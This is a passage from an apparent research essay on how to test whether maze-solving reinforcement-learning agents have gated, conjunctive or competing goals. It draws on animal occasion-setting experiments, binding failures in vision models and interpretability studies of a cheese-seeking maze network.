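Pearce's configural theory can explain many of these results without a gate. When the light comes first, only a fading trace of it remains by the time the food arrives, so the rat learns about a compound that is mostly tone and behaves as it would towards a tone. The response survives extinction because presenting the light alone hardly affects this compound, and it transfers poorly because replacing the tone changes most of the compound. Fraser and Holland therefore warn that passing two or three of the tests does not prove that a cue acts as a gate.

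The matched outcomes are a problem for the standard theory. An extended version solves it by linking the light, the sound and the sucrose to a shared internal unit, which a second sound that predicts sucrose can also activate. But the control cues that predicted sucrose should then have activated the same unit and shown the same advantage. The extended theory can explain why they didn't if cues further from the food contribute less to the unit, so that replacing one of them has too small an effect to detect. It can't explain an effect in the opposite direction. Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings found such an effect when they combined ordinary cues, but it appeared in only one half of each of two tests, and a further test showed no difference.

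Theories that rely on a fading trace have more trouble explaining an experiment on timing. In *Can existing associative principles explain occasion setting?*, Bonardi, Robinson and Jennings review this experiment, in which rats learned from an earlier signal whether food would come 6 or 30 seconds after a second cue began. The researchers then lengthened the gap between signal and cue from 5 to 29 seconds. This should have changed the trace beyond recognition, but the rats still responded at the right time.

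Other evidence is mixed. If a gate acts on the link between one cue and one outcome, exchanging the outcomes of two cues should weaken the gate. Holland found no weakening in rats, but other experiments in pigeons and rats found that gates were specific to the original pairings. Bonardi, Robinson and Jennings conclude that animals probably learn in both ways, and that configural learning alone is not enough.

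### The tests in a gridworld

A tester can adapt these experiments to a maze made of squares. In training, a yellow ring pays only if a lamp beside it is lit. A blue cross pays only on a striped floor, and a white star always pays. Three agents could all learn to prefer the ring with a lit lamp. One adds a value for the lamp to a value for the ring, another uses the lamp as a gate on its targets, and another values the ring and lit lamp only as a pair. Each test uses the same grey comparison object, whose value the lamp does not affect:

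| Change | Adds the lamp's value | Uses the lamp as a gate | Values the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit lamp stands far from the ring | Goes to the lamp | Goes to the ring | Goes to neither |
| Lamp goes out during the approach | Loses interest | May continue | Loses interest |
| Lit lamp beside the blue cross, plain floor | Visits the cross more | Visits the cross more | No change |
| Lit lamp beside the white star | Visits the star more | No change | No change |
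| Further training with the lit lamp alone, unrewarded | Visits the ring less | No change | No change |

Moving the lamp away gives the clearest result because the three agents then head for different places. It serves the same purpose as watching whether a rat rears or jerks its head.

The blue cross tests for transfer. Visits to it could rise because of the lamp's own value, so the tester also needs the white star, which never had a gate. If visits to the cross rise but visits to the star do not, the lamp is acting as a gate that extends to other gated targets. If neither rises, the agent may value the pair, or its gate may work only on the ring. The star also needs a comparison object attractive enough to keep the star's reach rate well below 100%.

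The extinction test only shows whether the lamp has a value of its own. It can't separate a gate from a conjunctive goal, because in either case the agent should keep seeking the ring when the lamp is lit. The test also requires the network to keep learning, and training on levels without reward may damage the agent's navigation. The tester should mix in levels with the white star and give a second copy of the agent the same amount of training with the lamp unlit, since the lamp is not the reason for a drop in ring visits if both copies show it.

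To present the cues in sequence, the tester lights the lamp for the first few steps and reveals the ring after the lamp has gone out. If the agent still seeks the ring more than it does without the lamp, the lamp can affect the preference without being present at the same time as the ring. If the agent does not, the result is weak evidence, because a network without memory can respond only to the current image. A network with memory might also combine the ring with a stored trace of the lamp, as configural theory suggests rats do. The tester can lengthen the gap between the lamp and the ring, as in the timing experiment, to see whether the preference persists at delays the agent never encountered in training.

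Unfamiliar scenes may also make an agent erratic. Zbozinek and colleagues suspected something similar in people, whose ratings for new combinations moved towards "completely uncertain". Moving an unlit lamp around the maze would show how much of any change comes from novelty. A large advantage of simulated agents over rats is that the tester can start every test from an identical saved copy, so no test affects the next.

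### Agents trained with a cue

Researchers often train agents on tasks in which a cue sets the current goal. In the Color-Cubes task of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives a target colour, finds the cube of that colour and then receives a new target. In *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* (2025), a single bit specifies which goal a maze agent should pursue. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2024) uses a less reliable cue. One pixel in a row beneath the maze indicates, with a certain probability, which colour of key to collect in the next room, and the relevant pixel may change at random times.

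Some tasks already present the cue and the choice in sequence. In one task from *A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association* (2021), the cue appears for five seconds while the agent can't move, and disappears before the agent sets out. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), the agent sees a coloured square in a corridor and later, after a distracting phase, sees four squares, one of which has the same colour.

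An agent needs the cue to do well on such tasks, but a good score doesn't show whether it learned a general switch or a separate response to each pair of cue and target. *Latent learning* (2025) comes closest to a transfer test. Its mazes contain 20 objects, of which 15 serve as targets in training, and the test cues the agent to find the other 5. Success would mean that the agent can apply a cue to an object that was never a target in that maze. Failure would be hard to interpret, because the agent may not have learned where the object is.

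Brown and Young gave their agents no cue signalling a change of goal, so their results provide little evidence about gated goals. No published experiment appears to use transfer, extinction or mid-episode tests to separate a gated goal from a conjunctive one in a trained agent, although researchers who studied a cheese-seeking maze network describe its goals as context-dependent. A first such test could use Color-Cubes with a small change. The target colour now changes after the agent collects a cube, but the tester could change it while the agent is still on its way to one.

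## Failures to bind attributes to the right object

An agent that seeks yellow objects everywhere can still produce an interaction if its network sometimes gets wrong which object is yellow. In a binding failure, the network registers the features in a scene but assigns them to the wrong objects. (An object too small to see, or a colour in a channel that the agent ignores, as in the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, is a failure of detection instead.)

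### The same features in two pairings

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) introduces the problem with two images. One contains a red square and a blue circle, the other a blue square and a red circle. Both contain red, blue, a square and a circle, so they cannot be told apart by a list of features. Psychologists use the term "binding problem" for the task of working out which features belong together.

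A network can lose the pairings simply by adding. Suppose it represents each object as a vector for its colour plus a vector for its shape, and the scene as the sum of its objects. Then

(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (blue + square) + (red + circle),

and no later layer can recover the difference. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the same ambiguity with a red apple and a green pear, and trace it back to work by Frank Rosenblatt in 1961.

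*Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) applies the argument to an animal choosing between two offers. If neurons merely add up their responses to each offer's position and value, the total preserves both positions and both values but not which value goes with which position. The pairing can be recovered if the two possible pairings produce total responses that differ by more than the noise.

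People also make binding errors, which the psychologist Anne Treisman called illusory conjunctions. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who sees a red circle and a green square but reports a red square. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) notes that people are prone to these errors when they have to process an image quickly, and can avoid them by attending to one object at a time.

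### How a misplaced colour becomes an interaction

One of the four agents behind the constructed table has a binding failure: outside the corner, its network gives yellow to the grey comparison object two times in three. If m is the share of episodes with a wrong assignment, the agent's reach rate for yellow objects is

0.90 × (1 − m) + 0.075 × m = 0.90 − 0.825m.

where 0.90 and 0.075 are the rates after a correct and a wrong assignment. The rate for red objects does not depend on m, so every 10-point rise in m outside the corner adds about 8 points to the interaction contrast.

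An error rate of two thirds is worse than chance. With two objects, a network that had no information about the pairing would be wrong half the time. The agent would then reach yellow objects outside the corner 49% of the time, and the contrast would be 0.36. For the reach rate to fall to 35%, the network must also be biased towards assigning yellow to the comparison object, perhaps because that object always stands in the same spot.

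Crowding is one reason why errors might depend on position. On an open grid of 5 × 5 squares, a corner square has 3 neighbours and the central square has 8. Suppose the network gives yellow to an adjacent grey object half the time whenever there is one, and otherwise makes no errors. The tester scatters grey objects at random over the other 24 squares. If the agent reaches red objects equally often in both places, this is the result:

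| Grey objects | Corner square has a grey neighbour | Central square has a grey neighbour | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 33% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 34% | 72% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 60% | 94% | 0.14 |
| 12 | 89% | 99.9% | 0.04 |

As a tester adds objects, the contrast rises and then falls, because in a very crowded scene the corner is hardly safer than the centre. The tester should therefore expect the reach rate for yellow to keep falling, but not the interaction to keep growing.

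### Pairings inside vision networks

How often networks lose the pairings is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from models trained to analyse images. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, separate two things that a network's internal representation Z can contain. The feature code F lists which features are present in the scene, and the object code O lists which combinations are. Binding information is

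I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Anyone who knows the objects also knows the features, so Huang and colleagues subtract the feature information, I(F; Z), to find what Z contains about the pairings alone. In the example with the square and the circle, the features are the same in both images. If the two images are equally likely, the pairing is worth exactly one bit, and a representation that only adds features contains none of it.

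To measure this, Huang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict from Z whether each possible object is present. A probe can recover only information that Z contains, and may miss some of it, so the result is a lower bound. Each image contained 18 objects, drawn from 8 colours and 8 shapes. The network, DINOv2-Large, divides an image into patches and keeps one vector, called a token, for each patch, plus a summary token for the whole image. The best probe recovered 48.5% of the binding information from the summary token and 92.2% from the full set of patch tokens. The summary token still contained plenty of information about individual features, since probes for single colours and shapes removed about 90% of the errors that a trivial guess would make.

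*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) describes a related experiment that used attribute swaps. Each scene had one small target, in one of three colours and one of two shapes, among 10 to 50 other objects. The researchers then swapped the target's colour, shape or both with those of another object, which left every object's position and the totals of each colour and shape unchanged. A classifier scored only if it named the target's colour and shape correctly both before and after the swap, which guessing would achieve 2.8% of the time.

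Every classifier was at least 99.6% accurate when the target was alone in the image. In the crowded scenes, classifiers that read a summary vector or an average over all patches scored 3.2% and 3.5% on the swapped pairs, while a classifier that learned to concentrate on a few patches scored 93.5% using the same frozen network. The first two seem to have relied on the total amount of each feature in the image. The averaging classifier's accuracy rose by 28 points when the number of decoys with the target's shape increased from one to three, and fell by 25 points with the same increase in decoys of the other possible target shape.

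The network therefore contained the pairings, but averaging made them nearly unreadable. The convolutional networks common in maze agents usually pass their whole grid of features to the next layer, so they don't have this bottleneck built in, though later layers may still discard the pairings.

### Distractors that share a feature

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make errors that look like illusory conjunctions. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) asked three of these models and 1,250 people whether an image contained a plain yellow square. When colour alone distinguished the square, the models made errors in fewer than 5% of cases, even among 256 objects. When they had to combine colour with other features, errors reached 40–50% in the largest and most varied displays, where guessing would give 50%. When shown 256 yellow circles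 and blue squares but no yellow square, the models reported seeing a yellow square more than half the time.

Models can also fail on crowded images for reasons other than binding. The same models missed about half of the plain yellow squares among 255 textured ones, even though texture alone was enough to identify the target. These were small models from 2025 that had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, so their exact error rates are weak evidence of how stronger systems would perform.

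In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) connected such errors to the models' internal vectors. They derived a vector for each combination of colour and shape from images of single objects, then showed the models scenes with 2 to 40 objects. The more similar the vectors of the target and the most confusable distractor were, the less accurate the models were. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. Similar distractors made the models miss targets and report absent ones. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that one of these models directed most of its attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

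Correlations like these don't show that a network uses the pairings it contains. Assouel and colleagues came closer to showing this by having a model name the one object missing from a caption. In a 3 × 3 grid, the model was right 99% of the time when every object had its own colour and shape, and 89% when objects shared features. It appeared to find the missing object by first working out its position, and its internal record of position was weaker when features were shared. When they replaced this weaker record with an average one from scenes with distinct objects, accuracy rose to 94%. In a 4 × 4 grid, the same replacement raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% for distinct objects. About half of the loss therefore came from the weakened record of position, and the source of the rest is unknown.

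### Counting

Suppose a scene contains five objects, of which three are yellow and three are gems. It may contain one, two or three yellow gems, and all three possibilities have the same feature totals. To count the yellow gems, a network has to settle for each object whether yellow and gem belong together. As Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, points out, the number of bindings grows with the number of objects to be counted. If a network gets each object right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all of them right in 77% of scenes with 5 objects but only 36% of scenes with 20. (Two errors can cancel, so the count itself will be right somewhat more often.)

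Dividing up the image helps. Izadi and colleagues drew three horizontal lines across each image and told the models to scan it section by section. GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 12% to 39% on flat scenes with 10 to 20 objects, but only from 30% to 36% on photographs. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained a model to state each object's coordinates, colour and shape before giving the total. After training on scenes with at most 10 objects, it could also count 11 to 15. The accuracy of a version trained to answer directly fell to 0% on these larger numbers.

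When a tester crosses shape with number, groups of identical objects are fairly safe from binding errors, because swapping the shapes of two gems changes nothing. Mixed groups are riskier. If a group contains two gems and one star, and the network attaches the gem shape to the star as well, an agent whose goal is exactly three gems will approach the group, and the tester will draw the wrong conclusion about its goal.

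### Evidence from agents that act

Binding failures could be either rarer or more common in a maze agent than in these models. They could be rarer because the agent only has to connect a colour with a place to walk towards yellow, and a convolutional network processes the colour and shape at one place together. But an agent that trained with a single object in each level never had to decide which of two objects was yellow, which could make failures more common. Brown and Young's agents chose fairly consistently between two objects in the same maze, which would be hard to explain if their networks often swapped the objects' features.

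*Psychlab* (2018) describes the most direct test, in which a reinforcement-learning agent called UNREAL did the same visual tasks as a human observer in a virtual laboratory. One task was a conjunction search, where only a combination of features identifies the target. After training, the agent was almost always right and responded equally fast however many objects there were, while the person slowed down as objects were added. The agent performed at chance when it had to notice whether one feature had changed between two displays, or keep track of moving objects, but the researchers attributed these failures to difficulty combining information over time. So reinforcement learning can produce an agent that binds features well when the reward depends on it. The experiment does not show whether agents bind features well when their training never required it.

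Pennisi, Budiono and colleagues (2024) found a clear, related failure in *Investigating Flexible Role Binding in AI Agents*. In their grid world, word blocks at the top of the screen determined which object the agent controlled and which was the goal. "Baba is you, flag is win" meant steering a white figure called Baba to the flag, and "flag is you, Baba is win" meant the reverse. The two rules contain the same blocks in different pairings, so switching between them is an attribute swap in which the attributes are roles.

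The agent completed 95% of training levels but only 4% of levels where the goal was in a new place, far below the 22% completed by random moves. With fixed roles, the same kind of agent completed 96% of such levels. A probe trained to read the current rule from the network's features did no better than chance. When the rule was presented more simply, with a green dot for one rule and an orange square for the other, a version of the network trained to copy the best moves completed 78% of the new levels. Without this hint, adding irrelevant objects to the training levels raised completion to 67%, though only in one successful run of an unstable procedure.

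The experiment is weak evidence that a maze agent would mistake a grey object for a yellow one, because this agent paired words with roles rather than colours with objects, and it had also memorised its training levels. But the experiment does show that an agent can score 95% in training without any readable trace of a pairing the task depends on.

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions also pick up the wrong objects. *InstructMove* (2026) reports 18 failures by a robot policy called π0.5. In 15 of them, the robot lifted an object that shared a salient feature with the target, such as a yellow lotion bottle instead of a yellow lemon. Such errors are not necessarily binding failures. The bottle is yellow, so the policy may have assigned the colour correctly but given too little weight to the shape, as an agent with additive values might.

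Clutter makes a binding failure somewhat more plausible. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a red block replaced a red apple in a simple scene, and the same policy correctly left the block alone in 85% of trials. On a crowded desk, the robot policies reached for almost any salient object. They would also do this if clutter only made objects harder to recognise.

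### Removing, spacing and crowding the other objects

The tester can change how easily colour could go to the wrong object while leaving the test object as it is. Three agents that could all have produced the constructed table then respond differently:

| Change to the scene | Gives yellow to the wrong object | Values yellow in the corner | Often fails to detect objects outside the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
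| Test object alone | Interaction vanishes | Interaction remains | Interaction remains |
| Grey object farther away in the image | Interaction shrinks | No change | No change |
| Grey objects beside the corner object | Reaches yellow in the corner less | Little change | Little change |

A scene with a single object is the simplest test for a binding failure, because the agent has no other object to assign the colour to. But removing the other object also raises every reach rate, since an agent with nothing else to do may walk to any object it meets. If all four rates are close to 100%, the interaction will disappear whatever the agent's goal. The tester can then count the steps the agent takes beyond the shortest route, which may still reveal a preference. Single-object scenes also prevent the agent from touching the object by accident on its way to the comparison object, so an interaction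 that disappears in them doesn't by itself prove a binding failure.

The tester can move the grey object further from the test object in the image while still leaving it available as an alternative. The tester keeps the grey object's path length from the agent's start the same, for instance by putting the two objects on opposite sides of the start. If the agent now reaches yellow objects outside the corner nearly as often as those in it, the earlier difference came from the neighbouring object.

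Crowding the corner with other objects should have the reverse effect. These objects should have the same shape as the test object, since distractors that share a feature cause the most errors. They should not be yellow, because yellow objects would give the agent more to seek, and they must not block the route.

Recording which wrong object the agent reaches helps identify binding failures. *ActionLens* (2026) uses a similar check for models that watch videos of two people and say what one of them is doing. Each question has three wrong answers, one of which is the other person's action. A model that errs at random would choose that answer in a third of its errors, but one model chose it in 53%. In a maze with three grey objects, one of them beside the yellow object, an agent with a binding failure should likewise reach that grey object in more than a third of its errors. The agent may also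 go there because of the object's position, so the tester should repeat the scene with a red test object and compare the results.

### Attribute swaps and a probe for the pairing

The opposite pairings that were useless for measuring an interaction are a good test of binding. One scene has a yellow object in the corner and a red one elsewhere, and the other swaps the colours. Both scenes contain the same features, so an agent whose network registered only which features were present would reach the corner object equally often in each. An agent that seeks yellow and binds correctly would go to the corner in the first scene but not in the second.

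For the agent in the constructed example, the swap must be between two positions outside the corner, since its network makes no errors in the corner. If the agent ignores the swap, it may have a binding failure, or it may have a strict conjunctive goal, in which case yellow has no value to it outside the corner. Repeating the swap with the two objects farther apart distinguishes these explanations, since only an agent with a binding failure should start to follow the yellow object.

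The tester can also look for the pairing inside the network by recording one layer's activity in many pairs of swapped scenes and training a probe to identify which object is yellow, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' tests on the summary token, linear probes recovered only 0.8% of the binding information beyond the features, while probes that could multiply entries of the vector recovered 38%. So when a linear probe fails, the pairing may still be stored in a form that the probe can't detect.

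A successful probe also needs a control, because it may have used something other than the pairing. Chodavarapu gave six vision-language models questions about how parts of a scene were related, then replaced every image with plain grey. The models still answered 66–95% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 33%. For a maze agent, the equivalent control is to train the same probe on scenes with the objects hidden. If it still scores above 50%, the maze layout predicts the colours.

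Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the pairing is present. Huang and colleagues warn that the network's later layers may be unable to use what a probe can read. The tester can check by editing the layer, as Assouel and colleagues did, to represent the opposite pairing while the image stays the same. If the agent turns towards the other object, its policy depends on the pairing. If it doesn't change course and the probe confirms that the edit worked, the policy probably doesn't use the pairing.

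## Competition between two drives

An agent that identifies every object correctly can still show an interaction if two of its drives pull it to different places. A drive is a tendency that a tester can strengthen or weaken separately from the agent's other tendencies. In the constructed example, one drive might take the agent towards yellow objects and another towards corners. The corner drive would act even when the corner is empty, whereas an agent whose only goal is to reach yellow objects in corners has no reason to visit an empty one.

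### Rules for combining two drives

The shape of the interaction depends on how the network combines the drives. If it adds them, the agent has additive values, and any interaction in the reach rates comes from the scale of measurement.

The stronger drive may instead determine the agent's behavior on its own, so a yellow object in the corner is worth only as much as its more attractive feature. In the ideal case, the agent never reaches an object with neither feature and always reaches one with either or both, so the interaction contrast of these rates is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

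Summed drives can look almost the same if they are strong. Suppose each drive adds 10 to an object's value, the baseline is −5, and choices follow the logistic rule. Replacing the comparison object with one worth 10 more lowers the baseline to −15 and separates the two rules:

| Comparison object | Rule | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | Sum | 0.7% | 99.3% | 100% | −0.98 |
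| Dull | Stronger drive decides | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% | −0.99 |
| Attractive | Sum | 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | +0.98 |
| Attractive | Stronger drive decides | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.01 |

One drive is enough to overcome competition from the dull object, so a second makes no difference. Only an agent that adds its drives together can overcome competition from the attractive object.

Two drives can also oppose each other at a single object. The agent behind the constructed table, for example, is attracted to the corner and averse to red. Its contrast is positive even if the aversion is equally strong everywhere, because outside the corner the aversion has little attraction to cancel.

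That agent reaches a red object in the corner much less often than a yellow one. An agent with a conjunctive goal would mostly walk to the grey comparison object instead, whereas an agent whose drives cancel may keep approaching the corner and turning back near the red object until time runs out. *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise* (2026) describes the same problem in robots that follow local gradients, where conflicting goals can create local minima that prevent progress. The tester therefore has to record timeouts separately from visits to the grey object.

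### A maze agent drawn to cheese and to a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in detail an agent with two such tendencies. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese, which they placed at random in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of each maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In a few mazes it reached neither.

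Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression was right 82.4% of the time on held-out mazes, which removes a little over a third of the errors. It used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any of them increased.

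These distances are substantially correlated. The two measured from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects. Accuracy fell to 75.9% when the distance from the cheese to the corner was left out, but only to about 82% when either one of the other two was. Mini and colleagues also checked 13 networks with training regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 squares. All 13 were less likely to go to the cheese when the walk to it was longer or when it was farther from the corner. In four of them, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had no effect or the opposite effect.

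Mini and colleagues then examined the 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of them, the high values followed the cheese around the maze. To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases if the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% if the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the choice mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carried some other information.

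When Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit sometimes failed, especially when the target was far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

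The researchers could also change the two tendencies separately. To make a "cheese vector", they subtracted the layer's activity with the cheese removed from its activity with the cheese present. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese. To make a "top-right vector", they subtracted the layer's activity in a maze from its activity in the same maze with a path opened to the extreme top right. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner. Applying both edits produced both effects, and Turner, who supervised the project, describes the resulting control as limited but substantial.

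### Context-dependent goals or two drives

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". They argue mainly that features of the maze predict which target the agent pursues, so the choice is not random. They also argue that being visibly close to the cheese activates the goal of reaching it, because straight-line distance seems to affect the choice even after they account for the number of steps. If the agent merely discounted distant rewards, only the number of steps would matter.

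But predictability is just as compatible with two drives that are always active and vary in strength. The regression itself has that form:

log-odds of reaching the cheese = k − a × (cheese to corner) − b × (steps to cheese) − c × (straight line to cheese),

where a, b and c are positive. This is a sum with no switch in it. A goal that turned off beyond a certain distance would produce a sudden drop there, and a good fit from a smooth curve gives no reason to expect one. It doesn't exclude one either, since Mini and colleagues did not compare the curve with a model that has a threshold.

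The two-drive account can also explain why the distance from the cheese to the corner matters so much. If the cheese is near the corner, walking to the cheese also brings the agent closer to the corner, so both drives favour the same general direction. On the context-dependent account, the agent may have learned to pursue cheese only when it is near the corner, because it always was during training.

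One result is weak evidence against a simple version of the two-drive account, in which the corner pulls harder at close range. If that version were right, the distance from the decision square to the corner should help to predict the choice. Mini and colleagues tried four measures of this distance, and none of them alone did better than always guessing "cheese". The evidence is weak because a variable improves accuracy only if it changes which outcome is more likely. Being close to the corner could lower the chance of reaching the cheese from 85% to 60% without changing a single prediction.

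The separate edits give qualified support to the idea that the agent has two drives. Adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the top-right vector did not weaken the pull of the corner, so each edit worked in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese vector also had much the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may have stopped the network from detecting the cheese rather than weakened its drive to reach it.

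Part of the disagreement is about words, since a drive whose strength depends on the situation is a gate that opens by degrees. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the related point that a fixed function can combine several drives into a single number, and that context-dependent weights can become part of the state description. So "context-dependent goals" is a fair description of the cheese network if it means only that the balance between the drives shifts with distance. The published evidence does not establish the stronger claim that the corner stops attracting the agent when the cheese is close, and two continuous drives explain a smooth trade-off more simply.

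### Later studies of maze networks

Two later projects suggest that drives need not correspond to separate parts of a network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where high activity in one channel seems to mean "go up". When the channel was highly active and the cheese was in its training region, going up almost always led towards the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in 95% of mazes with high activity, and usually missed the cheese. Editing the channel raised the rate of finding cheese in the bottom right corner from 40% to 52% over 1,000 mazes.

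The post proposes that many components each push for an action and that the final layers add up the pushes. This would be the summing rule, but the experiment did not test it against the alternatives. The same channel also appears to push the agent towards the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others, so by this layer the two drives are at least partly mixed.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that learned to collect a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem, in that order. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, it could go directly to any of these objects, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. In the network's first layer, some channels specialised in one object, and five of them each detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy. Later convolutional layers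 used the same channels for all the objects, at different levels of activity, so they had no separate channel for the blue key. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one of these later layers made the agent choose the green key first 94% of the time.

Training in stages can produce an agent that probably has two drives. Brown and Young found that maze agents kept some of the value they had learned for one object after 3 million more steps of training on another, even when the two objects shared no features. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses could therefore serve as a positive control. If the tests for competing drives don't detect them in such an agent, the tests are probably too weak to use on others.

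### Approach and avoidance in animals

Psychologists have a standard model of why an animal might stop short of something that both attracts and repels it. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* explains that the tendencies to approach and to avoid both grow as the animal gets closer, but avoidance usually grows faster. Approach is stronger until the animal gets close enough for avoidance to exceed it, so the animal tends to settle or oscillate around the distance at which they are equal.

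Suppose the agent drawn to the corner and averse to red has an approach strength of 10 − d and an avoidance strength of 16 − 3d, where d is its distance from the object in steps. Approach is stronger at 5 steps (5 against 1), and avoidance is stronger at 1 step (13 against 9). Both equal 7 at 3 steps, so the agent hovers there. If the tester weakens avoidance by 3 at every distance, perhaps by making the red paler, the balance point moves to 1.5 steps. Weakening it by 6 moves the balance point to zero, and the agent reaches the object. An agent that simply prefers the grey object would have no such stopping distance.

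Experiments on mice illustrate why the path matters as well as the outcome. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, hungry mice could get food only by stepping onto an electrified grid. Currents of 0.12 mA and 0.7 mA reduced eating by similar amounts, but the mice moved around the chamber very differently under the two currents.

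Animals may also turn back partway. *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach* reports that rats travelling along a track to food near a robot turned back more often after the robot had attacked them. They did not turn back more often on the way home, so general confusion or a wish to explore can't easily explain the change.

### The race-model inequality

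Two drives that both favour an object may bring the agent there sooner than either would alone, even if the network never combines them. *Redundancy Gains in Absolute Judgments of Loudness and Brightness* traces this idea to the psychologist Raab, who described two processes that run in parallel, with the faster one triggering the response. Slow responses become rarer because both processes would have to be slow. Another psychologist, Miller, worked out how large this benefit can be:

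F_AB(t) ≤ F_A(t) + F_B(t).

Here F(t) is the share of episodes in which the agent has reached the object by time t. The subscript AB stands for an object with both features, A for yellow alone and B for the corner alone. In a race, the agent has arrived by time t only if at least one drive has taken it there, and the probability that at least one of two events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Psychologists apply the inequality to separate signals and also to two features of one object, as *Measuring facial identity and emotion integration using the redundancy gain paradigm* does with faces.

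The bound relies on context invariance, meaning each process runs at the same speed whether or not the other signal is present. *Semantic congruency modulates the speed-up of multisensory responses* distinguishes this from statistical independence, which is needed only to predict an exact value. If yellow alone and the corner alone each bring the agent to the object 60% of the time, an independent race predicts 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% for both together. If the data violate the bound, either the drives do not race or one changes the other's speed.

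At the end of the episode, the inequality becomes p11 ≤ p10 + p01. This is the rule from the sufficient-cause test, which the constructed table breaks. The tester can also allow for accidental contact. If it is equally common in all four cells, F_A and F_B both include it, so the sum counts it twice and the bound tightens to

F_AB(t) ≤ F_A(t) + F_B(t) − F_0(t),

where F_0 is the share for an object with neither feature. Moving everything to one side shows that a race can't produce a positive interaction contrast at any time t. Two racing attractions therefore cannot explain the contrast of 0.50 in the constructed table.

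The inequality distinguishes drives that act independently from signals that the network pools, but it doesn't show whether the pooled value includes a bonus for the pair. An agent can therefore violate the inequality without having a conjunctive goal, as the additive agent that passed the sufficient-cause test does.

The usual measure of time would be misleading in a maze. Suppose corner objects are 4 steps from the start, other objects are 12 steps away, and the agent always takes the shortest route. It reaches yellow corner objects in 84% of episodes and objects with only one of the two features in 60%. After 10 steps, it has reached 84% of the yellow corner objects, 60% of the red corner objects and none of the yellow objects elsewhere. Since 0.84 is more than 0.60 + 0, the data seem to break the inequality, but only because the agent needs 12 steps to reach the yellow objects outside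 the corner.

The tester should therefore measure t as the number of steps beyond the shortest path, which is zero for every direct walk, whatever its length. This also measures hesitation, which in a maze agent appears only as wasted moves, because the network does the same amount of computation at each step. The tester should include moves into a wall and steps spent standing still, and treat an episode that times out as one in which the agent never arrived. Testing the inequality at many values of t makes a chance violation more likely, so the tester should choose a few in advance.

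### Separating the features and varying the distance

The most direct test for two drives is to put the features on different objects. The tester places a yellow object away from the corner and a blue one in it. Three of the agents discussed so far should behave differently:

| Test | Values yellow in the corner | Drawn to yellow and to corners | Drawn to corners, averse to red |
|---|---|---|---|
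| Yellow elsewhere, blue in the corner | Little interest in either | Goes to one of them | Goes to the blue object |
| Same scene, longer walk to the corner | Little change | Chooses yellow more often | May give up on the corner |
| Red object in the corner, grey elsewhere | Mostly goes to grey | Goes to the red object | Hovers near the corner |
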